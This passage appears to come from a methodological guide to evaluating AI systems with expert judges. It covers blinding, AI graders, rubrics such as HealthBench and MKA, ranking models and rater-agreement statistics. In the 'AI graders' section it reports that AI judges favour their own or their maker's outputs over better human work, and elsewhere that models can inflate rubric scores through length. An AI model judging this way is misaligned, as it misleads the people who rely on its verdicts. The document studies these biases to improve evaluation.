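Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez, in *Towards Modeling Human Expertise*, tested both ideas. They couldn't pay experts, so they chose a task people might enjoy, picking a wine to go with a dinner. Three experts and a rule-based program worked through 42 cases over four sessions. In the last three sessions, the researchers compared one expert's responses with those of that expert's agent.

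| Session | Answers that matched | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 14 | 24 of 49 |
| 3 | 17 of 28 | 61 of 98 |
| 4 | 8 of 28 | 82 of 122 |

The agents matched their experts on only 40 per cent of the answers and 62 per cent of the ratings. They always had an earlier response by the same person to draw on, so the mismatches arose largely because the experts had changed their minds, which is a problem for anyone who relies on expert panels. Knauf and colleagues attribute some of this to experts interpreting the cases differently the second time, and taste in wine may be less stable than medical opinion. Even so, an agent that copies an expert perfectly one day may be a poor copy a month later, and it gets worse the longer it goes without new input.

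The database did better. In the fourth session it supplied 24 old answers that nobody on the current panel had given, and the panel rated two of them best.

### AI graders

Language models have become the usual substitute for scarce experts because, unlike software that repeats old verdicts, they can judge answers that nobody has seen before. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader from GPT-5 that reads two pieces of work and picks the better one, as the human experts do. They scored agreement as 1 if two graders gave the same verdict, 0.5 if only one of them called a tie and 0 if they picked opposite winners. Average agreement was 66 per cent between the AI grader and human experts, and 71 per cent among the experts themselves.

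The five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance, since graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Agreement was also lower for the more capable models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's, and these are the models that people most want to compare. The experts had the same difficulty, but the AI grader had a further problem with capable models from OpenAI, its own maker. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. They left 12 of the 220 public tasks out of automatic grading, some because the grader had no internet access or could not run the necessary software. They do not regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

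Hong reported that models showed the same bias when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work in November 2026, preferring their own output to better human work. This is a serious fault in a judge meant to compare models with people. Running more comparisons doesn't correct it, because the AI grader has the same bias in each one, whereas the different tastes of ten human graders partly cancel out.

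Developers can reduce the problem by fitting the AI judge to a panel of experts. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed senior experts about how they assess AI answers to questions about the news, and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts applied the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then adjusted an AI judge to match the experts' verdicts as closely as possible. On political neutrality, the judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' agreed verdicts; F1 falls with both missed faults and false alarms. On the quality of cited sources, the judge did much better than leading models that had not been fitted.

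This is good evidence that a model can learn a panel's standards. It can't show that the standards are right, because the team checked the judge only against the panel's verdicts. If the experts overlook a fault, they mark the answer as sound. A judge that flags the fault is then counted as wrong, and the next adjustment makes it less likely to flag such faults again. Using several experts helps only if they overlook different things.

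For example, if a developer fits a grader to the majority verdict of the three meningitis experts, the grader learns that "tuberculous meningitis" was the wrong answer for that patient. It may then mark down every program that suggests tuberculosis in a similar patient, without C there to disagree.

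## Blinding and how it fails

Blinding withholds information, other than an answer's content, that could change how judges rate the answer. Many papers report only that their judges were "blinded", but evaluators can withhold several kinds of information, and withholding each kind protects against a different bias.

| What the judges do not know | Bias this prevents |
|---|---|
| Who or what produced each answer | Marking an answer up or down because of its author |
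| That an AI took part at all | Hunting for signs of a machine, or distrusting every answer |
| What the researchers expect to find | Giving the researchers the result they seem to want |
| Which answers form a pair | Rating one answer by its contrast with the other |
| How other judges rated the answer | Following a senior or confident colleague |

Few studies withhold everything on this list, and a pairwise comparison can't conceal the pairing. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* told its three cancer specialists that every answer came from an AI, but not which one. If the specialists rated AI answers more harshly because they came from an AI, they probably did so for every system, so the ranking of the systems would not change. However, their absolute ratings would be difficult to compare with ratings of doctors.

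### MYCIN before it was blinded

The developers of MYCIN learned about this problem from two studies in the 1970s, which they describe in *The Problem of Evaluation*. In the first, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood, and approved just under 75 per cent of it. The team then improved the program considerably and recruited ten evaluators, half of them from other centres. Approval was again about 75 per cent.

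The developers could not tell why the improvements had made no difference. Disagreement among experts was one possible explanation. The evaluators also knew they were assessing a computer, and their comments suggested they held it to a different standard. One objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and that a judge would have to see the patient, though a human consultant advising from the same chart would have had the same limitation.

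MYCIN's approval was no higher in the later, blinded study of meningitis, but that study covered a different disease and used deliberately difficult cases. Comparing the three studies therefore can't show how much the evaluators' attitude to computers had lowered the program's approval.

### The same text under different labels

Measuring the bias requires keeping the text the same and changing only the label. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose the passage that better matched the named style.

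| Labels on the passages | People chose GPT-4's | AI models chose GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when the passages were unlabelled, and had no clear preference when they were labelled correctly. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' choices by 34.3, so removing labels matters more when AI graders replace human judges. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers also rated research papers lower when told that AI had done all the work, but not when told that it had only assisted.

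A source label matters most when the two sides would otherwise score about the same. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, showed 1,454 members of the public a reply to a patient's question, written by either a physician or a chatbot and attributed to one or the other at random. On a five-point empathy scale, the chatbot's replies averaged 3.65 when labelled as a physician's and 3.30 when labelled as a chatbot's. The physicians' replies averaged 2.58 and 2.33. The physician label raised scores by about 0.3 points, while the chatbot led by about a point under either label. The size of the label effect is somewhat uncertain because, after exclusions, the groups told that a chatbot wrote the reply were only half as large as the others.

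Some experiments find that authorship labels have little or no effect. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026), labels did not systematically change the average ratings that 254 readers gave very short stories, although the readers assumed that the "human" stories had taken far longer to write. In *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, students thought better of identical feedback when it seemed to come from a teacher, but most of the differences were not significant, and the students made more revisions when the feedback was labelled as AI-generated. None of these experiments tested specialists judging work in their own field. The MYCIN comments suggest that specialists can be affected too, but they don't show how large the effect is.

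### How judges recognise the source

Removing labels does not help much if judges can recognise a model from its output. For GDPval, OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames, but Patwardhan and colleagues concede in a footnote that graders may still have recognised the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Nobody knows whether recognition helped or hurt the models, since a grader who spots an AI may be biased for or against it.

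Length can reveal even more. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) collected 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to an advice service, and compared the replies of the service's physicians with those of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and shuffled each pair. The three evaluators still identified the chatbot's reply 98.6, 100 and 100 per cent of the time. Its replies had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. Response time would have been another clue in a live exchange, because the physicians typically took between half an hour and two hours and the chatbot took a few seconds.

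The evaluators preferred the physicians' reply in at least 97 per cent of pairs, but they knew which reply was which, so their preference may partly reflect prejudice. Their complaints about factual errors are harder to dismiss. For example, ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, which is an error regardless of who wrote it. When blinding fails, judgements that others can check lose much less of their value than general impressions of quality.

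Even codes that replace the models' names can reveal which model wrote an answer if they stay the same across questions. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* gave each model the same letter for all 40 questions, so a reviewer who recognised model C once could have identified all its other answers. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* avoided this by reshuffling the codes for every question.

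More thorough cleaning of the answers may still fail to blind the experts. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models answer questions about mouth cancer better when they can look up the official guideline. Answers written with the guideline usually cited it, so the team deleted the citations from all the answers. Three experts then guessed whether each answer had drawn on the guideline, and 98.5 per cent of their 1,498 guesses were right. Vollmer and colleagues declared that the blind had failed and stopped using the experts' ratings as their main evidence. They relied instead on logs of what each model had looked up, and on an AI judge that was not told which answers used the guideline. They acknowledge that the AI judge's close agreement with the experts does not show that it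 was free of their bias.

Blinding does not always fail so badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that experienced running coaches often could not tell an AI's half-marathon plan from an expert's, and that university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones. Evaluators can't assume that a blind will hold or that it will fail.

### Protecting the blind or testing the real product

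An evaluator could remove most of these clues by rewriting every answer in the same style and at the same length. Patwardhan and colleagues chose not to because they wanted to keep the work as the models had produced it. Graders had liked Claude's page formatting and slide layout, and removing these would have left them judging work different from what a client would receive.

The effect of putting outputs in a common format depends on the type of output. A prescription is a list of drugs and doses, so MYCIN's evaluators could reformat all of them without losing anything. But an editor who shortens a referral letter may remove a useful warning or repair a confusing sentence, and the specialists would then be partly judging the editor's work.

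Some researchers leave the answers unedited and correct for style afterwards. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, had three orthodontists score answers by three AI models to messages from invented patients. In English, Gemini scored highest, at 4.04 out of 5, followed by GPT-4o at 3.86 and Claude at 3.85. But its answers averaged 547 words, about twice as long as the others', and longer answers generally scored higher (a correlation of 0.75). After a statistical adjustment for length, Gemini's overall lead became a small deficit. Length could therefore explain the lead, but the extra words weren't necessarily padding, because some of them may have answered the patient's question more fully.

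The best solution is often to settle the style before the test. If the hospital in the referral-letter example only accepts letters on a one-page form, the program and the doctors should both write on that form. The specialists then see the real product, and the form hides many differences in layout and length. If the product has no fixed format, one panel can judge the content in plain text while another judges the original version. A program that does well only in the original version may have scored well because of good presentation or because the judges recognised it.

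### Asking judges to guess

Evaluators can check whether blinding worked by asking judges, after they finish rating, to guess where the answers came from. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for judging studies of medical language models, recommends this check because style can defeat what it calls "naive blinding". The orthodontic study shows that the results need careful interpretation.

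After scoring the answers, each of the three orthodontists saw 30 of them again and either guessed which model had written each one or said "unsure". They were right 42, 38 and 47 per cent of the time. Ozcan and Allaf compared these figures with a chance level of 33 per cent and concluded that the blinding had worked.

A chance level of 33 per cent assumes that a rater always names one of the three models. If a rater says "unsure" for a share u of the answers, and those replies count as wrong, the share that guessing would get right is

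(1 − u)/3

A rater who chose at random among all four options would be right only 25 per cent of the time. Suppose the third orthodontist said "unsure" nine times and recognised the model in 14 of the other 21 attempts, or two out of three. The score would be 14 out of 30, or 47 per cent, when guessing on those 21 would have produced 23 per cent.

If the "unsure" replies are left out instead, chance returns to 33 per cent, but fewer guesses remain. Ozcan and Allaf do not say how they counted the "unsure" replies. They probably left some replies out or gave partial credit, because neither 42 nor 38 per cent can be a whole number of answers out of 30.

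The mix of answers also affects the chance level. The researchers had excluded 48 Gemini answers in Turkish that broke off mid-sentence, which left 120 answers from Claude, 120 from GPT-4o and 72 from Gemini. A rater who said "Claude" every time could expect to be right 38 per cent of the time. The check was also small. Even if all 90 guesses counted and were independent, the 95 per cent interval around the average would run from about 32 to 53 per cent, so the orthodontists may have been guessing or may have recognised a fair number of the answers. Evaluators can avoid these problems by requiring a guess every time, asking separately how confident the judge is, and showing equal numbers of answers from each source.

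Scores well below chance are also a warning that blinding may have failed. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters compared pairs of treatment plans, one by GPT-5 and one by an expert, and tried to pick out the AI's. One rater was right in only 1 pair out of 18, which a person guessing would do about once in 14,000 attempts. This rater could evidently tell the two kinds of plan apart but mistook the AI's for the expert's, so any prejudice in favour of human work would have helped the AI.

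Judges who guess the source correctly may have inferred it from an answer's quality rather than its style. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the effect held for both human and AI pictures. Vollmer's experts may likewise have recognised some guideline-based answers because those answers were more complete. Asking judges to explain each guess helps to distinguish the effects of style and quality. "It cites nothing but sounds like the guideline" suggests that style revealed the source, while "it got the staging right" may only mean that the judge was assessing quality, as intended.

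Judges still have their prejudices when blinding works. The mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* could not tell AI advice from an expert's, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. This bias favoured neither side because their beliefs were unrelated to the true source, but it would have favoured the expert if they had been able to guess correctly.

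### A protocol in full

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) describe their blinding in unusual detail. They wanted to know whether extra training had made a Google model better at conducting a patient's first psychiatric interview.

1. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, communicating by text chat. The same psychiatrist played a given patient with both the trained and the untrained model.
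2. The researchers randomised and balanced the order of the two interviews and left 48 hours between them, so that neither model would always benefit from going second.
3. The psychiatrists rated each interview immediately afterwards, without knowing which model they had spoken to.
4. The researchers put the transcripts into a standard format and removed anything that identified the AI.
5. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts, which they did not see in pairs. They had not taken part in the interviews, so a pleasant or irritating conversation could not colour their scores.
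6. The researchers fixed the main outcome before they unblinded the results.

The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios. But it took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the untrained model, and no standard format can hide that difference. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shown the psychiatrists playing patients which model they were talking to. They add that the independent scores did not rise significantly with the difference in length. The correlation was 0.18, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.43, so a moderate link remains possible. Asking the psychiatrists and the independent raters to guess which model was trained, and why, would test the blinding more directly.

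In *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models*, Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues (2026) had five psychiatrists rate psychological profiles written by GPT-4.1. The instructions did not say whether a person or an AI had written the profiles. Epifani and colleagues admit that the style may have suggested the answer and that they did not ask the raters who they thought the writer was. Three of the five raters also co-wrote the paper, so they almost certainly knew they were studying a language model.

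Sometimes a paper's account of its blinding is contradictory. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* (Sönmez, Yetkin and colleagues, 2026) lists Sönmez among seven blinded raters, then states that Sönmez had helped to prepare the answers and so was not blinded.

### Whether to tell judges about the AI

Keeping judges unaware that an AI is involved gives the strongest protection against prejudice, and neither Colby's interviewers nor MYCIN's judges knew. But it also means that experts give their time and judgement to something they might have refused to support. A specialist may not want to help validate a product that could replace colleagues, or to appear in its advertising as an expert who approved it.

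Withholding a fact is less serious than stating a false one. Haverals and Martin told some readers that GPT-4's passages were by Queneau. A study of labels can hardly avoid using false ones, and Princeton University's ethics board approved the experiment. A company validating a product doesn't need to lie about who wrote an answer, because it can leave the author's name off.

Researchers do not always think they owe judges an explanation. Sönmez and colleagues did not count their raters as research participants and concluded that the study needed neither ethical review nor informed consent. This is easier to defend when the raters are colleagues who know they are assessing chatbots than when they are outside experts who do not know. Schmidgall and colleagues obtained both ethical approval and the psychiatrists' consent.

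A compromise is to tell judges part of the truth. Participants in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* knew that the study compared types of written response, but not which type they were reading. The company testing referral letters could tell its specialists that software may have written some of the letters, and promise to reveal which ones at the end. This might make the specialists more suspicious of every letter, including the doctors', but by now many would suspect AI anyway. If the company has a strong reason to say nothing at first, it can ask the specialists to agree to receive incomplete information, explain everything after they have made their guesses, and let them withdraw their ratings before publication.

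## Rating scales and rubrics

Judges who don't know where an answer came from need a way to record what they think of it. No instrument captures an expert's whole opinion, and the main ones leave out different parts.

| Instrument | What the judge records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Whether the work meets a standard | How far above or below the standard it is |
| Action scale | How much someone must do before using the work | The harm if nobody does it |
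| Opinion scale | An impression of a quality, such as accuracy from 1 to 5 | A fixed meaning for each number |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two pieces of work is better | Whether either is good enough |
| Rubric | Whether the work meets each item on a list | Anything missing from the list |

An "accept" or "reject" verdict is easy to act on, but it doesn't distinguish a letter that barely fails from one with an error that could kill the patient. MYCIN's judges used three categories, which were only slightly finer.

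### Scales tied to an action

Before radiotherapy, software can outline the organs that the beam should avoid. In *Evaluation of AI-based auto-contouring tools in radiotherapy*, Wang, Tam and colleagues (2025) had five cancer doctors score the outlines from two commercial programs by how much editing each outline needed. A score of 0 meant that starting again by hand would be faster, 1 meant major changes, 2 minor changes and 3 none. The doctors are all estimating how much work is left for them to do, though they may differ about what counts as minor.

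The team also measured how much each outline overlapped with the one used to treat the patient. This overlap correlated only weakly to moderately with the doctors' scores (0.34 for one program and 0.58 for the other). Both programs' optic nerve outlines scored above 2 on average despite low overlap, which is a harsh measure for small structures. One program's prostate outlines had good overlap but scored below 2 on average.

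Both programs averaged 2.17 overall, but this average is a poor guide to how much editing their outlines would need. An average of 2 could mean minor edits to every outline, or no edits to half of them and major edits to the rest.

In *A Systematic Quality Scoring Analysis*, Rauseo, Omer and colleagues (2022) found a similar tie between a program and the people who normally outline the heart's chambers on scans. Four clinicians scored each outline without knowing which had drawn it, and both averaged 3.78 out of 4. But on slices near the base of the heart, the program averaged 3.42 and the people 3.57. A hospital could use that result to decide which slices a doctor should check.

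### Opinion scales

A score of 4 out of 5 for accuracy doesn't correspond to any particular action. One judge may give it to an answer with a trivial mistake, and another may give it to an error-free answer that didn't impress them.

Labelling the numbers on a scale does not always make the scores clear. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists rated accuracy, completeness and safety on a scale where 1 meant "disagree", 2 "unsure" and 3 "agree". An average of 2 for safety could mean that every psychiatrist was unsure, or that half thought the answer safe and half thought it unsafe. The scale combines the quality of the answer with the judge's confidence, and evaluators should ask about the two separately.

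### Turning choices into a ranking

Pairwise choices produce a list of wins and losses. Evaluators often turn it into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The model gives each contestant i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

The difference in strength is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, known as the log-odds:

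βᵢ − βⱼ = ln[P / (1 − P)]

If judges prefer program A to program B 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the difference in their strength is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If B beats C equally often, A is about 0.81 stronger than C. The model predicts that A will beat C 69 per cent of the time, even if no judge has compared them. Elo ratings, used in chess, express the same idea on a different scale, where a 60 per cent win rate corresponds to a difference of about 70 points.

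With many contestants, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. This only works if a chain of comparisons links all the contestants. A program that wins every comparison has no finite estimated strength.

The model also assumes that a single scale can explain the judges' choices. Suppose judges prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of strengths can reproduce all three preferences. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that judges preferred factually wrong answers to short or ungrammatical ones, and proposed separate Elo ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language.

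A ranking can't show that any contestant is safe, because the formula uses only the differences between strengths. Adding 10 to every strength changes none of the predictions. Five programs that all recommend dangerous doses could therefore get the same strengths as five safe ones.

Evaluators can give the scale a reference point by including work that experts have separately rated as barely acceptable. But a program that scores 0.41 higher on the scale than this work still loses to it 40 per cent of the time.

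### Averages, vetoes and minimum scores

Averaging several ratings can hide a dangerous fault in a single program. Suppose specialists score the referral-letter program from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions, and give it 5 on nine of them and 1 on safety. Its average is

(9 × 5 + 1) / 10 = 4.6

A program that averaged 4.5 on every dimension, including safety, would rank below the dangerous program. Tripling the weight of safety would still leave the dangerous program with a score of 4.0.

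One remedy is a veto, which outright fails any work with a specified fault. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a related rule in PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on tasks in a simulated patient-records system. An agent succeeds only if it passes both the automatic checks on its actions and a rubric assessment of its reasoning and documentation, so good documentation can't make up for a missing action.

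When any judge can veto a letter, one false alarm is enough to reject it. A panel of six judges who each wrongly veto 5 per cent of sound letters will reject about 26 per cent of those letters, assuming the errors are independent. It is often better for a veto to trigger a second look by somebody who can see the reasons for it.

Another remedy is a minimum score. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, used 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. An answer that meets s criteria scores

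max(0, s − 9) / 21

so it gets nothing until it meets ten. They chose ten because that was the average for answers written by physicians. The best model met 52.1 per cent of the criteria but scored only 32.9 per cent under this rule.

Most of the difference comes from how the score is calculated, though Zheng and colleagues present it as a gap in the models' coverage of what a case requires. A model that met exactly 52.1 per cent of the criteria in every case, and so never fell below the minimum, would still score about 32 per cent. The rule also doesn't automatically reject unsafe answers. All 30 criteria count equally, so an answer can meet 25 of them and still leave out a vital warning. Zheng and colleagues leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

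Evaluators can also report harm separately. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) scored ten models on how often they showed helpful behaviour and how often they avoided harmful behaviour. The best and worst models were 15.9 percentage points apart on helping and 38.6 apart on avoiding harm. Rankings changed with the weight given to each measure, so a single total would have depended partly on an arbitrary choice. Separate scores leave that choice to people using the benchmark, who may care far more about one kind of harm than another.

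### The halo effect

Separate ratings only help if judges rate each quality separately. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives the usual definition, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of particular qualities. A judge who likes a fluent, well-organised answer may also score it higher for accuracy without checking the facts.

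Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by changing the tone of AI answers. They told language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample carefully themselves. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

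In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to different questions. These answers deserved low marks for relevance, but their facts were no less true. The crowdworkers also marked them down for factual accuracy.

These judges were not specialists, who are more likely to notice a false statement in their own field. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated ChatGPT's answers above other therapists' on all six dimensions. A halo effect could produce that result, but so could answers that were better in every respect. An evaluator could test for a halo effect by showing judges the same advice in polished and rough versions. If the polished version scores higher for accuracy, the judges are rewarding its style.

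Researchers can also look for a halo effect in ratings they have already collected. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) does this for AI essay graders by fitting a statistical model that accounts for how good each essay is and how strict each grader is. If a grader that scores an essay higher than the model predicts on one quality also tends to do so on the others, it probably isn't judging the qualities separately.

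### How physicians wrote and applied HealthBench's rubrics

Rubrics are meant to limit the halo effect by replacing "How accurate is this answer?" with narrower questions, such as whether it tells the patient to call an ambulance. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging the AI's next reply in each. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. Dangerous advice lowers an answer's score but doesn't disqualify it, so an answer that earns 40 points and loses 10 for dangerous advice still ends up with 30.

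An average over thousands of conversations can also hide unreliable behaviour. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than their average.

Physicians still disagreed when they judged answers against specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met one of 34 widely used criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they split in 22.5 per cent of cases. They split most often when the conversation left out information or was ambiguous (28.0 per cent). When the medicine was uncertain but the conversation was clear, they split 13.4 per cent of the time, hardly more than when there was no uncertainty. Writing fuller cases might therefore reduce disagreement more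 than avoiding controversial subjects would, although missing information explained only a small part of the overall variation.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench does not explain why one criterion is worth more than another or link its criteria to medical evidence. GAPS generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes the source of each item easier to check, but removing experts from the writing may make the rubrics worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test in which AI judges were about 27 per cent more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-written ones.

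OpenAI followed HealthBench in April 2026 with a harder test of 525 tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. *HealthBench Professional* explains that at least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each task. Physicians also wrote their own answers, with web access and no time limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that they scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. The outlet notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. However, OpenAI had deliberately chosen cases that were difficult for its models.

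Most of the physicians' advice may have been acceptable despite their score of 43.7. Physicians in the ClinConsensus study likewise met only 34 per cent of criteria that other physicians had written. A rubric lists everything its writers would like to see, while a busy doctor may write only what the patient or colleague needs. A chatbot can meet more of the criteria by writing more, and OpenAI adjusts the scores for length to reduce this advantage. Researchers would have to ask experts directly whether the physicians' shorter answers were good enough.

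OpenAI says in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop its latest health benchmark, which deals with mental health. The benchmark covers everyday stress and difficult relationships, which OpenAI says earlier tests neglected in favour of emergencies.

### Factual checks in MKA

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) narrowed the questions much further in *MKA*. Their Google DeepMind benchmark, published in November, gives AI agents 200 professional tasks that involve reading material such as blueprints, medical scans and maps. An expert wrote a rubric for each task, and the rubrics contain 14,284 pass-or-fail checks, about 71 per task. A typical check states the value that a spreadsheet should contain and how much error is allowed.

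Three experts independently graded one piece of AI work on each of 50 tasks, and any two of them agreed on 99.8 per cent of the checks. Singh and colleagues say this agreement is expected because the checks are objective. The study also left out the checks with the lowest weights. By contrast, experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) rated simulated counselling from 0 to 10, and on most scales only 20 to 26 per cent of the variation in individual ratings came from real differences between the conversations.

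The agreement in MKA shows that graders can apply a list consistently. But whoever wrote the list had already made the difficult judgements, such as which findings matter, how much each is worth and how much error to allow. Agreement among three people grading from that list cannot show whether another architect would have written a very different one for the same building.

Narrow checks probably improve the judging of facts that an expert can specify in advance. A grader who has to compare a floor area with a stated figure has little reason to be swayed by attractive slides, and may catch an error that a general reader would miss. But a rubric can miss faults its author did not foresee. If a referral letter included the patient's medicines, allergies and reason for referral, but also described a heart attack the patient never had, it would get full marks unless the rubric had an item for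 invented history.

MKA's method of adding up checks also misses some of what an expert would notice. Nearly 30 per cent of the checks depend on earlier ones, as when a recommendation relies on a measurement, but the score doesn't account for these links, so a report based on a misread drawing can still earn points for its layout. Singh and colleagues decided against requiring work to pass every check, because one minor mistake would fail the whole task. Their AI grader also wrongly fails about 2 per cent of the checks that experts pass. At that rate, if the errors were independent, flawless work would pass all 71 checks only about 22 per cent of the time. Requiring work to pass only a short list of essential checks would avoid most of this problem.

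Designers who want high agreement may also be tempted to drop questions on which experts differ. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed well on how far an AI's replies soothed a distressed person (kappa 0.80), but much less on how far the replies endorsed what the person said (0.40). Dropping the second question would make the ratings look more reliable, but they would no longer measure endorsement, and a chatbot that endorses a distressed person's false beliefs could do serious harm.

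Singh and colleagues did not ask their experts whether they would accept each piece of work as a whole, so the study can't show how much the checks leave out. The company testing referral letters could find out by having one group of specialists grade letters against a rubric. A second group, who have not seen the rubric, would say whether they would act on each letter and whether it contains anything dangerous. If the second group rejects letters that score highly on the rubric, their reasons will show which items to add.

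## Agreement between raters

Two specialists who read the same referral letter can reach opposite verdicts. If this happens often, the share of letters that pass depends heavily on which specialists judge them. Evaluators therefore usually have several judges rate the same outputs and report how much the judges agreed.

### Four measures

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance, such as the 50 per cent that GDPval's graders would have reached by tossing coins.

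Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If each judge accepts a share p of the answers, Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². Kappa is 1 when judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. Cohen's version handles two judges, and Joseph Fleiss's version handles more.

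Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For categories, disagreement can be the share of mismatches. For numerical scores, it can be the average squared difference, so 1 against 5 counts much more than 4 against 5. Alpha can also be calculated with missing ratings, which makes it useful when each judge sees only some of the answers.

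The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in numerical scores according to its source:

ICC = σ²(answers) / [σ²(answers) + σ²(judges) + σ²(error)]

The first term is the variation between answers that the judges recognise in common. The second comes from some judges being stricter than others, and the third covers everything else, including one judge's dislike of a particular answer.

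Leaving out the term for judges gives an ICC that measures consistency instead of absolute agreement. Suppose one specialist gives three letters 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. They agree on the order but never on a score, so the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute agreement ICC is 0.67. The consistency version is enough for ranking programs, but if a letter needs a 4 to pass, these two specialists will disagree about the second one. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating both, because a gap between them shows that some judges score systematically higher.

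The table is adapted from the overview by Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

| What the judges record | Two judges | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Unordered categories, such as diagnoses | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered grades, such as minor or major edits | Kappa weighted by the size of the disagreement | Krippendorff's alpha or ICC |
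| Numerical scores | ICC or Krippendorff's alpha | ICC or Krippendorff's alpha |

### When nearly every answer is good

Kappa can be close to zero even when judges agree on almost every item. In this invented example, two specialists each judge two batches of 100 letters.

| | Half the letters are poor | Nearly all the letters are good |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 90 |
| Both reject | 45 | 0 |
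| Only the first accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the second batch, each specialist accepts 95 per cent of the letters. Verdicts given at random at that rate would match about 90 per cent of the time, so the specialists have almost no room to agree more often than chance.

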